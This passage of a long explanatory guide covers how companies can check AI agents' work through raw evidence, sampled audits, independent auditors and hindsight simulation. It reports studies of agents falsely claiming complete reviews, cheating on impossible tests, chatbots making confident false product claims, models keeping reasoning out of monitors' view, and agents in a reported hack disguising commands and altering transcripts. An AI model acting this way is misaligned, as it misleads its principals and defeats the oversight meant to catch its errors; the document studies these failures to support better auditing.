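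The third study tested the interface described at the start, which did not reliably improve accuracy (72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one). Calculating from the paper's averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface and accepted the other 11, a false acceptance rate of 46%. The difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the old interface.

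The apparent gain in speed when catching errors is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The only measured effect whose interval excludes zero, and then only barely, is the rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer. On this evidence, the new interface did not help people catch more errors, and it probably made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

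Participants tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, but the mistake was elsewhere. This fits the results of Jain and colleagues. The new interface showed ticks beside the raw evidence, which was a set of highlighted screenshots. The ticks may have cancelled out the benefit of the screenshots, but nobody tested the screenshots without the ticks.

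### What the judge never gets to see

Genuine evidence can mislead if the AI has chosen it selectively. An agent might quote a contract as ending "on 31 December" but leave out the next sentence, which renews the contract unless someone gives notice. One participant in the Microsoft studies objected that an agent's citations force people to check its answer by retracing the agent's steps. Another could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

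In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, quotations did no measurable harm even when the AI's verdict was wrong. But that AI had been trained to look for evidence on both sides, and it was checking someone else's sentence. An agent trained on human approval may choose more one-sided quotations when it defends its own work. People who saw two opposing arguments were no more accurate than people without assistance, so adding the opposing argument is not an easy solution. However, that display was twice as long as any other, and people may have stopped reading.

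A complete record avoids selective quotation, but it can be too long to read. Participants in the first Microsoft study found the agent's record wordy and repetitive. Another AI could read the record and point out what matters. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. Its test, AgentMonBench, has 300 examples from software engineering, divided into three equal parts.

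In the first part, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's description, and the model had to notice which of the program's behaviours the description no longer covered. In the second, they changed five behaviours in each program so that the program still passed its existing tests but no longer matched its description. The third part used real sessions between programmers and AI agents. The researchers cut off each session just before the programmer objected to a decision the agent had made, and the model had to identify that decision and the evidence for it.

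Eight models read the raw records of these real sessions. Depending on the model, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. The researchers then used a program to group each record by what the user had asked, what the agent had done and how it had responded, with every item linked to its source. With the grouped records, the models' results ranged from 37% to 61%. The program follows fixed rules, so it makes the evidence easier to find without judging the agent's work.

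Longer sessions made the task harder. For three of the models, the average hit rate fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest. Grouping the evidence added about 11 percentage points in the longest sessions, less than half of the loss.

A model can also get better at finding the evidence without understanding it any better. In the programs with altered behaviours, grouping raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60.

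These figures may understate the models' ability, because each session had only one reference decision, and a model that pointed out a different but equally important one got no credit. The monitors were also AI models, so the test does not measure how well people would do with the same records. The results still show the risk of letting an AI decide which passages the lawyer reads. If the AI misses the relevant passage in half of the cases, even a skilled lawyer will not see it in those cases.

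Sun and colleagues also tried their method on five research tasks. In one, an agent's check of its connection to an outside service had passed, but the record showed that the check had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. A judge who saw only "check passed" would have taken it as evidence about the final state of the system, which nobody had examined.

A judge can have the right passage on the screen and still not understand it, as happened to five participants in the experiment with silent coding defects. A lawyer is qualified to interpret a renewal clause but perhaps not a transcript full of commands, so the company may need an engineer to read the transcript and the lawyer to read the contracts.

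### The declining value of visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text may reveal an intention or a doubt that the final report omits. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might not remain useful.

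By December 2026 there was evidence that they had been right to worry. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some weakened faster than they had expected.

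A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The results show that a model can do more of its thinking where nobody can read it. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents routinely hide their thoughts.

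This makes the absence of warning signs less reassuring. Suppose 10% of an agent's reviews contain a serious problem, and that when there is one, the agent mentions it in its reasoning with probability *d*. After reading reasoning that mentions no problem, a judge should put the remaining chance of one at

0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9)

if the agent never mentions a problem that isn't there. For *d* = 0.9 this is about 1%, so reading the reasoning is very informative. For *d* = 0.3 it is about 7%, and the judge has learned little. A principal rarely knows *d*, and the institute's results suggest that it may be lower for newer models than for older ones.

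If the agent's reasoning does admit a problem, such as "file 17 returned no text, so I'll assume it is standard", the lawyer has an excellent reason to open file 17, even if the agent left much unsaid elsewhere. Visible reasoning is therefore still worth searching for problems, but the lawyer should not use it to rule them out. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the ability to monitor an AI in terms of its actions, outputs and other available evidence, and most of that evidence remains when the reasoning becomes less informative.

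### Using raw evidence in the contract review

The company could put these findings into practice as follows.

1. An engineer uses a simple program to turn the transcript into a list of the 40 contracts, with the number of characters of text that the agent received from each. The list contains nothing that the agent wrote.
2. The lawyer counts any contract with little or no text as unread, whatever the report claims.
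3. The lawyer opens the contracts at the flagged pages and reads the whole section around each quotation that they check.
4. The lawyer searches all the contracts for terms of their own choosing, after a colleague has made the scanned ones searchable.
5. The engineer checks whether the agent changed any contract file or sent any messages.
6. The lawyer records a verdict and only then reads the agent's explanation. The lawyer may change the verdict afterwards, but has to name the passage or record that justifies the change.

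The first two steps would expose the nine scanned files in a few minutes. They work because they require evidence that the agent read each contract, so the lawyer no longer gives it credit just because no error appears. That mistake made hiding an error worthwhile in the example by Lang and colleagues. The list should also include each contract's page count, because if the agent had received only the first few pages, the number of characters would be suspiciously low for the contract's length.

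The search in the fourth step gives the lawyer a way off the agent's path, and could turn up the clause on page 14.

The order in the last step guards against overreliance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make a first decision before seeing it. But nobody has tested the whole sequence, and it takes longer than reading the report. A company could reserve it for cases where accepting work that missed its goals would have serious consequences.

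The company should also test which aids help its own reviewers, because the benefit of quotations disappeared as raters gained practice. It can reuse the pages with planted errors from the blind comparison, giving the lawyer the agent's quotations for half of them and only the contracts for the other half. It should then compare how many planted errors the lawyer caught in each half, not how confident the lawyer was. If the lawyer catches as many without the quotations, the company can stop supplying them.

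## Auditing a sample of the AI's claims

The lawyer can do a spot audit, checking a random sample of the agent's claims against the contracts and the transcript instead of opening all the raw evidence. The company can use the result to estimate how far to trust the remaining claims. How many claims the lawyer should check depends on how often agents' reports are false, and recent estimates range from one report in a thousand to more than half.

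### How often agents misreport their work

The highest rates come from jobs much like the contract review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files in a test called OverclaimBench. Two of the five jobs involved documents, such as a collection of mathematical proofs, and three involved code, such as a payments service due for release. Each set of files was small enough for the models to take in at once, so no agent had to skip any. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

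A program searched each transcript for text from each file. It counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line unique to that file. Agents still left at least one file uncovered in 774 runs (67.9%). An AI judge then classified what the agent had told the user about the gap. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could count how many the agents missed.

| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
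|---|---|---|---|
| The agent falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| The agent did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| The agent admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| The agent covered every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |

Agents therefore misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, either by making a false claim or by staying silent, even though the user had asked them to explain what their review covered. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

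Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. Their miss rate was almost the same as the 57.5% across all incomplete runs, so the false claim isn't a sign of unusually poor work for an incomplete run. The harm comes from the unread files, since agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 2% of the others. The false claim then removes the user's reason to check the files the agent skipped.

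In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, and so counted as complete, the agent had read less than half of the lines. In another 1,200 reviews, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents or forbade them to. Delegation improved coverage, but when a delegated review was still incomplete, the agent left the user unaware of it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

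Studies of ordinary use report much lower rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe overselling of success in about 1% of them. The rate was around 2% in the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also used SWE-chat but looked for any false or unsupported claim about the work.

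| Study | Material | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 test runs | The user would not learn that files were unread | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from SWE-chat | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Zhang | 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Zhang | 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |

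Two of these studies drew on the same public collection, so the twentyfold gap between them comes mostly from their different definitions. Yang and colleagues counted a report that announced "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button. Zhang counted overselling as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, and tuned the AI judge to avoid false alarms. But Zhang applied the same definition to both collections, so the difference between 1.8% and 0.1% must come from the users, their tasks or their models.

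OverclaimBench's rates are high partly because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, with large collections and evidence spread over several files. Simpler jobs did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to all work by agents. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder on that model.

A company that has never audited its own agent could start by assuming a rate near 37%, since it can't know in advance which false claims would be serious for it. Yang and colleagues caution that this figure describes their sample and not the whole collection. Developers' own disclosures are less useful for estimating a rate. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, but a list of cases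 doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

Most false claims rest on real work, which makes them easy to confirm by mistake. Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had taken back after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different place from the one the user was waiting on. An auditor who checked only whether the tests had passed would have approved that report.

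### Choosing the claims and checking them

The company could audit the contract review as follows.

1. The lawyer splits the report into claims that evidence could contradict. "I read all 40 contracts and the remaining clauses are standard" becomes 40 claims that the agent read a particular contract and 40 claims that this contract holds no further risky clause. The 23 flags bring the total to 103.
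2. The lawyer picks out the claims that would cost the company most if they were false, and checks all of them.
3. After delivery, a colleague with no stake in the result draws a random sample from the rest.
4. The lawyer compares each sampled claim with the raw evidence and records it as confirmed, refuted or undecided.
5. If a claim turns out to be false, the lawyer looks for the cause, checks every other claim that the same cause could affect, and asks the colleague for a second random sample.
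6. If the agent then corrects its work, the audit starts again with a new sample.

A random sample keeps the lawyer from checking whichever claims are easiest to check, as participants in the Microsoft studies did. Drawing the sample after the work is delivered prevents the agent from taking special care over the claims the lawyer will check.

Sampling makes sense only for claims that take a lot of work to check. With the engineer's list of how much text the agent received from each contract, the lawyer can settle all 40 claims about reading at once. The lawyer can then spend the time saved on claims that a contract has no other risky clauses, since checking each of those requires reading the whole contract.

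The high-stakes claims in the second step should be checked separately, because a random sample will probably miss any particular one. If one supplier accounts for half of the company's spending, the lawyer should read that contract even if the sample doesn't include it. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating on the claims that decide what people accept, deploy or build on. The lawyer should leave these claims out of the estimate for the rest, because they weren't chosen at random.

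People easily forget the third possible answer, "undecided". Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, writes that most agent setups count a check that never finished as a pass. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) instead describes a code-review design that uses checks run independently of the agent and gives no verdict when no such check exists. If the lawyer confirms 15 of 20 claims, refutes two and cannot decide three, the sample's error rate is between 10% and 25%, and the company should report that range.

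The rule in step 5 matters because false claims tend to cluster. Yang and colleagues had firm labels for 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and their published error rates imply that about a fifth of those claims were false or unsupported. If such claims were spread randomly across reports of similar length, roughly 70% of reports would contain at least one. Only 37% did, and 57 of the 435 reports had three or more. In the contract review, a lawyer who finds one false claim about a scanned file should therefore check all nine scanned files.

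Searching around an error finds more errors than random checking would, so the estimate of the overall error rate should use only the randomly drawn claims, including those in the first sample. Before the audit, the company should also write down how many errors will trigger a second sample. Otherwise the lawyer may dismiss the first error as an isolated slip, although one error in 20 random checks is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%.

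The last step prevents a common mistake. If the lawyer finds two errors in the sample and the agent fixes only those two, the errors outside the sample remain.

### What a clean audit proves

As in a pilot, the chance of seeing at least one failure grows with the size of the sample. For a share *p* of false claims and *n* random checks, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When 5% of claims are false, an auditor needs 59 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. When 20% are false, 14 checks are enough.

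The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when the lawyer finds no errors in *n* checks. The highest error rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*. After 59 checks without an error, the lawyer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the claims are false. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error.

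These formulas work best when the number of claims is large. With only 40 contracts, the lawyer can calculate the exact odds by counting combinations. The company's statement requires a full reading of eight contracts. If the agent missed a clause in nine of the 40, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those nine is 90%. If it missed a clause in only one contract, the chance of sampling that contract is 8/40, or 20%. If the lawyer finds no missed clauses in the eight contracts, as many as 11 of the others could still have them, at the same 95% level.

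Whether eight contracts are enough therefore depends on how this agent usually fails. Given its costs, the company decided to accept the review only if it was more than 90% sure that the agent had missed no clause. Suppose 70% of the agent's reviews are good. If its bad reviews typically miss clauses in nine contracts, a clean audit raises the probability that this one is good from 70% to 96%. The probability rises only to 74% if they typically miss a clause in just one contract, so the company should then either reject the review or have the lawyer read many more contracts.

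### Correcting the agent's own success rate

A company that delegates a thousand tasks a month may care less about any one of them than about how many succeed. Suppose the agent reports that it completed 92% of 1,000 tasks. Reviewers check a random 100. The agent had reported 92 of these as done, and the reviewers confirm 78. The company can adjust the agent's figure for all the tasks by the error that the reviewers found in the sample:

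92% + (78% − 92%) = 78%

Here the result equals the confirmed share of the sample only because the agent claimed the same share of successes in the sample as it did overall. If it had claimed success on 95 of the sampled tasks, the sample would look slightly more successful than the full set of tasks, and the corrected estimate would be 92% + (78% − 95%) = 75%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, because it combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. The agent's claims serve as the predictions. The uncertainty depends on how often claim and check disagree. If all 78 confirmed tasks were among the 92 claimed, they disagree on 14 of 100, and the standard error is

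√(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The 95% interval is then roughly 71% to 85%. Without the agent's claims, the reviewers would have had to check about 140 tasks to get an interval this narrow. The claims help more when they match the actual outcomes more closely, and they don't help at all if the agent reports success on every task. The sample also has to include tasks that the agent reported as failures, since some of those may have succeeded.

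The correction can be far larger than in this example. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated conversations in which an agent handled a customer's request to an airline or a shop and could change the customer's records. An AI judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcripts and passed 95.6% of them. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations. By their labels, the judge had wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. Subtracting the wrong passes from 95.6% and adding the wrong failures gives a corrected success rate of about 57%. With only 120 labels, this rate could easily be off by ten points, but that is much less than the 38-point correction.

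Im deliberately included conversations on which automatic judges disagreed, so not every conversation had the same chance of selection. Im then weighted each sampled conversation by how many of the 2,160 it represented. A company can use the same method to audit suspicious work more heavily and still get a fair overall estimate.

### When the threat of an audit works

An audit can also change behaviour before anyone checks anything. Suppose a freelance reviewer gains *g* from a false claim that nobody catches and loses *L* if somebody does, and let *q* be the chance of being caught. Lying brings (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average, which is less than nothing when

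*q* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If skipping nine of the 40 contracts saves the freelancer €900 of work, and getting caught would cost €8,100 in future business, any chance of detection above 10% should deter the freelancer from skipping them. A lawyer who reads eight of the 40 has up to a 90% chance of opening a skipped one.

*Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a field experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, tested this on people in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Olken measured how much money went missing by having engineers independently estimate what each road had cost to build. The government normally audited 4% of such projects. When officials told villages that an audit was certain, missing spending fell by eight percentage points. Some money still went missing, probably because inspectors can overlook a theft and the thefts they find can go unpunished. The *q* in the formula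 is the chance that an inspection happens, finds the problem and leads to punishment.

An AI agent has no future business to lose. If *L* is zero, the formula requires *q* to exceed 1, so no audit could deter the agent. Developers can penalise it mainly through training, where they decide which behaviour earns reward. If a convincing false claim earns one point and one that the developer catches loses nine, honesty earns more reward once the developer catches more than 10% of false claims. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI did something similar with its model o3, reducing false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. They might have done worse without such training, but it did not solve the problem.

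A principal who uses a finished model can only tell it that someone will check its work. In *Truthgate* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet worked on 60 impossible programming tasks, where an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. Adding one sentence to the request reduced the cheating. One version said that a person would review the work, another said that the session was recorded, and a third told the agent not to write code that singles out the tests. The third worked best, and the other two worked equally well. *Truthgate* takes this as evidence against the idea that the model fears a particular detector. The model may instead be using the sentences to infer what the user wants, in which case a company could write "list every file you could not read". Such an instruction is easy to add, but OverclaimBench also asked agents to explain their coverage, and most incomplete reviews were still misleading.

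A study by Xinya Du, which Zafar describes, examined whether expecting review changes the quality of an agent's work. In 855 sessions, Anthropic's Claude Code either wrote fast code for graphics processors or repaired a planted bug. In some sessions the agent received only the plain task. In others it also learned that its code would become training data for a new model, and in some of these it was told either that no human would review the code or that a senior engineer would check every line. When the agent had an hour to work, about nine in ten of its graphics programs passed under every description, and it fixed the bug in all 162 repair sessions. Sessions in which nobody would review the code ran 25% longer, which doesn't suggest that the agent was making less effort.

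An earlier run of Du's experiment found a lower pass rate without the promise of review, but it stopped the agent after 20 minutes, which penalised slower sessions. In the larger rerun, the gap was smaller and inconclusive. The study can't show whether promising review affects honesty, because it scored only the code, not the agent's reports. The promise also always appeared with the remark about training data, so the study can't separate their effects. On this evidence, a company should not rely on announcing an audit instead of doing one.

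### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors may have their own reasons to overlook problems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid these auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher.

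For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant than auditors under the usual arrangement, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Even so, it is unusually good evidence, because the researchers had independent measurements to compare with the auditors' reports.

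The manager who chose the agent is like a factory owner. The company's statement already keeps that manager out of the verdict, and the manager should also have no say in which lawyer audits the agent or whether that lawyer gets more work. The company can copy the repeated measurements by asking a second lawyer to recheck a few of the audited contracts without seeing the first lawyer's findings. Im points to earlier research showing that AI judges favour their own output, so an AI auditor should not be another copy of the agent's model if the company has an alternative.

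Independent auditors also need access to the evidence. In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by researchers who did not work for OpenAI but spent a total of six days at its premises. OpenAI held the records and could redact the published report. The researchers write that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that they saw only a small part of the episode.

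Some of that evidence was no longer reliable. Axios reports that the agents had found a way to appear to run one command while secretly running another, and that this altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. Auditors have to assume that the agent could not edit the record, so the company should store transcripts where the agent cannot change them.

### When the auditor is wrong

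The judge in Im's experiment shows how badly an AI auditor can do. It wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations. By the human labels, the agent had handled about 43% of the conversations incorrectly, so the judge accepted roughly 92% of the bad ones (*f* = 0.92). It also accepted about 97% of the good ones (*s* = 0.97). Of the work it accepted, 58% was good, compared with 57% of all the work. Yet it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same conversation twice, so a company that tested it only for consistency would have rated it highly.

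In 11 of the 120 labelled conversations, the agent had made a change that the rules forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, with or without the written rules. The strongest model Im tried passed six without the rules. When given the rules, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. However, someone had to specify beforehand which requests called for a change, and the program could not tell whether a permitted change was the right one.

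GPT-4.1-mini is an old and small model, and newer auditors do much better on a narrower question. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and transcripts and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. When they told it what kinds of misreporting they had seen in other sessions, it found 87% and wrongly flagged only 2% of the faithful claims. They warn that the model and their own labels may share some errors, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

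The figure was still more favourable in *Mind2Web 2*, a 2025 test of AI web search that used AI judges to score long answers with citations. Human evaluation found the judges correct 99% of the time. Each judge followed a script written for one task, which broke the verdict into small questions, such as whether a cited page supported a price. The researchers and their helpers spent at least 1,000 hours on the 130 tasks and their scripts, so this approach is worthwhile only for checks that a company will repeat many times. Tasks had 34 small questions on average, so a judge that got 1% of them wrong would still make at least one mistake on about 29% of answers.

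A clean audit is less informative if the auditor overlooks errors. If the auditor recognises a false claim with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding a false claim when 5% of claims are false, a perfect auditor needs 59 checks, while GPT-6 Astra with the simple question would need 99. An auditor that recognised bad work as rarely as Im's judge did would need nearly 800.

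People make mistakes as auditors too. Im and a colleague separately judged the 120 conversations using the same written policy, and they disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of them. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had followed the policy. After they met to align their criteria, agreement on the policy question rose to 74%. Annotators who weren't colleagues might have agreed even less. People also struggle with long searches. *Mind2Web 2* found that the best AI system beat people on some tasks that demanded great attention to detail, and attributes this to human fatigue and limited working memory.

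Im settled the disagreements by having the annotators meet and justify each final label from the evidence. The company could do the same for claims that the first lawyer refutes or cannot decide. It should also have the second lawyer recheck a few claims that the first lawyer confirmed, because errors the first lawyer missed would not show up as disagreements.

A company can also use both kinds of auditor. The AI auditor checks every claim, the lawyer checks random samples of the claims it flagged and of those it passed, and the company corrects the AI auditor's overall figure the same way it corrected the agent's. Suppose a fifth of all claims are false and the AI auditor is as accurate as the guided version of GPT-6 Astra. The lawyer's 100 checks would then estimate the error rate as precisely as about 360 checks without the AI. If the AI auditor is as poor as Im's judge, the lawyer's sample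 will also reveal that.

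## Rating the work after its consequences are known or simulated

An audit can establish that the agent read all 40 contracts and described them correctly. But the company wanted the review to decide which contracts to renegotiate, and it may not know for a year or more how those decisions turn out. If the lawyer rates the review on delivery, part of the rating is a forecast. In a hindsight rating, the judge rates the work after seeing its consequences or a simulation of them, which replaces some of the forecast with observation.

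### How an AI's words can distort a forecast

In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, judges went wrong because they couldn't see everything the agent had done. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study people who see their whole conversation with an AI but have to guess what will come of it. For each possible state of the world *w*, let *U*(*w*) be the utility the person will get if *w* is the true state, given what the person goes on to do. The conversation then has two values:

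foresight value = Σ *P*ₚₑᵣₛₒₙ(*w*) × *U*(*w*)

hindsight value = Σ *P*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ(*w*) × *U*(*w*)

The foresight value uses the person's own probabilities at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value uses probabilities from a world model, a program that predicts consequences without seeing what the AI told the person. The AI's words affect both values through the person's decision, as good advice should, but only the foresight value also rises when the AI makes the person more optimistic.

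In one example, a simulated shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. Only the shop's chatbot has access to the televisions' details, so the shopper has to ask it for them. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a television without 8K has a utility of −1. The utility of buying an 8K television is the price of the cheapest one divided by the price paid.

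| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shopper bought it, which resulted in a utility of −1. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, which resulted in a utility of 1.

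Suppose the shopper gives B a probability *q* of being suitable. If B is suitable, it is also the cheapest suitable television, so the foresight value of buying it is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. A confident recommendation might raise *q* to 0.9 and the foresight value to 0.8. If the chatbot had said that the resolution wasn't specified, *q* might have been 0.3 and the value −0.4. The television is the same in both cases, but a chatbot that learns from immediate ratings is rewarded for making the false claim.

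A judge who sees only the advice can rank AI systems in the wrong order. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a language model acting as judge gave the top rank to the system whose decisions led to the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions, but it gave the kind of long, confident answers that such judges tend to reward. The outcomes were calculated rather than observed in real life, and the researchers say the result needs testing with other judges and tasks.

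### Training with simulated consequences

RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It adds a step to RLHF, the usual training on human ratings.

1. A shopper asks the chatbot about three products.
2. The shopper buys one of them or nothing.
3. The world model simulates the outcome, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. A rater who knows both the conversation and the outcome compares this shop's service with another's and picks the better one.
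5. Training adjusts the chatbot toward the kind of answer that wins these comparisons.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. In the main experiments, one large language model served as the shopper, the rater and the world model, and the chatbots were smaller models. Each training set contained 10,000 comparisons.

One of the chatbots, trained on immediate ratings, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but an average utility of −0.71, meaning that its customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18. Hindsight training also raised utility in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice. Another chatbot, given hindsight training only on shopping, answered 52% of general factual questions correctly, compared with 38% after training on immediate ratings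 and 41% before either kind of training.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios, with a set requirement and answers prewritten by one of the two chatbots. Participants decided what to buy, if anything, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing got no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

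| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop owner who saw only the first row would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good. The second row shows a gap of more than a point, in the same direction as the gap in utility. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had done.

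The study made it easy for the second rating to be accurate, though. Participants learned whether the product met the requirement, which is the main thing the utility score measures. Real consequences are rarely so clear. Participants didn't learn whether a cheaper product would have been suitable, so someone who bought television A had no reason to feel bad about overpaying by $422. They also weren't spending their own money.

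### Does a simulation help a person judge one piece of work?

The study is evidence that people change their ratings when they learn the true outcome, and that a chatbot serves people better if its training uses ratings that take simulated outcomes into account. But the people in the study saw only true outcomes, which the researchers had scripted, and the rater that saw simulated outcomes was a language model. The study therefore doesn't show that a simulation would make a person's verdict on a particular piece of work more accurate, so it doesn't establish that the company should show its lawyer simulated consequences.

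The researchers checked whether the language model behaved like people. In ten scenarios, 30 people each dealt with two shops and said which they preferred. The majority agreed with the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But agreement in ten out of ten scenarios is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and the researchers don't describe showing these people an outcome before they chose. The check therefore provides little evidence about how people would react to a simulated outcome.

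No one seems to have directly tested how simulated consequences affect human judges. The closest evidence comes from a pilot study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), in which lay people made decisions about loans between private individuals. Some saw an AI's recommendation together with the predicted result of each option, such as the profit in dollars. They relied on the AI more than people who saw no explanation or a different kind, especially when the AI was wrong, and became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. These predictions were presented as reasons to follow the AI's advice, whereas the world model in RLHS is separate from the chatbot. A separate simulation might do less harm, but a lawyer could still trust it too much.

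A lawyer who has to accept or reject one review would also need a simulator that is right about the details of that review, and simulators tend to do better on averages. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared simulated and real studies of AI interviewers and found that their average scores correlated strongly on 10 of 12 measures, though the researchers warn against relying on simulation alone for people's subjective experience. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users who correct a coding agent with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The simulated users predicted well when a person would object (an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), but identified what the person was objecting to in only 67% of cases. Average scores from simulations could still help a company choose between two agents.

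Studies of AI agents that consult a simulation before acting have mixed results. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) found that previews of the next screen helped agents choose better actions and stopped them from repeating actions without making progress. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a simulation hesitated, overanalysed and misinterpreted what they saw. A preview therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, though people may react differently from the agents in either study.

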